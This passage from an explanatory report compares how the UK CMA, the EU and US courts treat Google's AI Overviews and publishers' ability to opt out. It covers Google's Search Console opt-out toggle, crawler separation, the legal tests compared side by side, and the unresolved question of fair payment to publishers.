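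The CMA's rules cover publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers shown to people in the UK. Under them, Penske could keep *Variety* out of the summaries Google shows in London but not the ones it shows in Los Angeles. The CMA added a ban on retaliation because publishers might fear that Google would demote them in other countries.

Many publishers wanted Google to run one crawler for Search and another for AI. The CMA thought separate crawlers would be about as effective as better controls but would cost more. Googlebot accounted for roughly half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would burden websites as well as Google. The CMA also declined to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or to make Google ask permission first.

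| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU investigation under Article 102 | Opened, with no legal deadline | Opened December 9, 2025 |
| UK rules on publishers' content | Final | Imposed June 3, 2026; in force six months later |
| Page-by-page control under those rules | Final, but not yet in force | Due nine months after June 3, 2026 |
| UK rules on fair ranking, including in AI Overviews | Final | Introduced June 2026 |
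| UK rules on user choice in search | Proposed | Consultation opened September 23, 2026 |
| UK rules on paying publishers | Not yet proposed | None |

The CMA announced the ranking rules two weeks after the publisher rules. They cover fair treatment of businesses in search results and don't give publishers another way to opt out of AI Overviews. The CMA's *Google’s general search services* (2026) shows that the agency published responses to the user choice proposal on October 26 and was still analyzing them.

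### Google's new switch

Google moved toward an opt-out as the British rules took shape. It said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" one. By March 18 it was "developing" one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026). It announced a test of the opt-out on June 3, the day the CMA imposed its rules.

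The control is a switch in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. Every site is included unless its owner opts out. A site that opts out no longer appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features in Google's Discover news feed, and Google stops using it as a source for those answers. Google says opting out won't affect a site's ranking in the rest of Search.

Google first offered the switch for leaving AI Overviews to British sites. On July 9, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) reported that it had appeared for some sites in the United States and elsewhere. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* also describes a release to only some owners. Google offers the switch to American publishers voluntarily, and neither British law nor Mehta's ruling would stop Google from removing it for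 readers in the United States.

The first version of Google's Search Console opt-out toggle did less than the CMA requires. It applied to a whole site, so a publisher couldn't withhold its interviews while leaving in its event listings. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* noted that the accompanying reports also lacked the click figures Google had to provide from December.

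Publishers might not make much use of even a perfect opt-out switch. Going by Pew's figures, a typical publisher that opted out would lose around a ninth of its clicks from pages with an AI Overview, and it would win back few readers if Google could write the summary from competitors' articles. The switch may be more valuable as a threat in negotiations over payment, but Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out.

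### The legal tests compared

| | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Sherman Act, Section 2 | EU Article 102 | UK conduct requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be an agreement? | Yes | Not for monopolization | No | No |
| Market power | Needed in most cases | Monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of it | Dominance | Strategic market status |
| What must be shown | An unreasonable restraint of trade | Improper conduct that wins or protects a monopoly | Exclusion of rivals or exploitation of trading partners | A rule would serve a legal aim at a proportionate cost |
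| Are unfair terms enough? | No | No | Yes, in principle | No violation is needed |

The legal test affects how far Google can rely on its argument that Search is one integrated product. That argument defeated Penske's claim that Google ties AI Overviews to Search. Google made much the same argument to the CMA when it opposed separate controls for each AI feature. The CMA decided against those controls, but for a different reason, that they would make the system too complicated. It still required a control that separates the AI features from the rest of Search. The CMA has the legal power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine. This power resembles a ban on tying but doesn't require proof of a separate market for AI summaries.

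The outcomes differ partly because private companies brought the US cases, and regulators don't need antitrust standing. But even the US government would have to prove harm to competition, whereas the CMA could act on the ground that publishers lacked a fair choice. The British rules don't compensate publishers for past losses.

### Objections to these rules

Google and its allies argue that such rules slow down new products. Consistent with that argument, AI Overviews reached France more than two years after the United States, though the delay alone doesn't show that regulation caused it. French users may also have lost little by waiting. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Americans who saw no AI Overviews were just as satisfied with Google as those who did.

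Summaries could also get worse if good publishers leave. Google warned the CMA that page-by-page opt-outs would produce a "fragmented and inconsistent user experience" and force it to re-crawl sites constantly. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and expected little loss of quality, since Google has a huge index and can pay for material it needs. But publishers gain bargaining power only if summaries are noticeably worse without them, so if the CMA is right that few users will notice, Google has less reason to pay.

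Google also objected that it would face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals. This is true, but the CMA answered that those rivals don't control access to search. The CMA made some concessions, such as dropping a plan to make Google publish figures on the accuracy of its AI answers, a requirement its competitors wouldn't have faced.

Setting a fair price is the hardest problem, and neither regulator has solved it. The Commission refers to "appropriate compensation" without saying how to measure it. The CMA put off the question of payment, but said it would bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. The 2024 act gives the CMA an unusual last resort. If Google broke a future rule on fair payment, the CMA could have Google and a publisher each name a price and then choose one of the two. It couldn't choose a figure in between, so each side would have a reason to name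 a price the CMA might accept.
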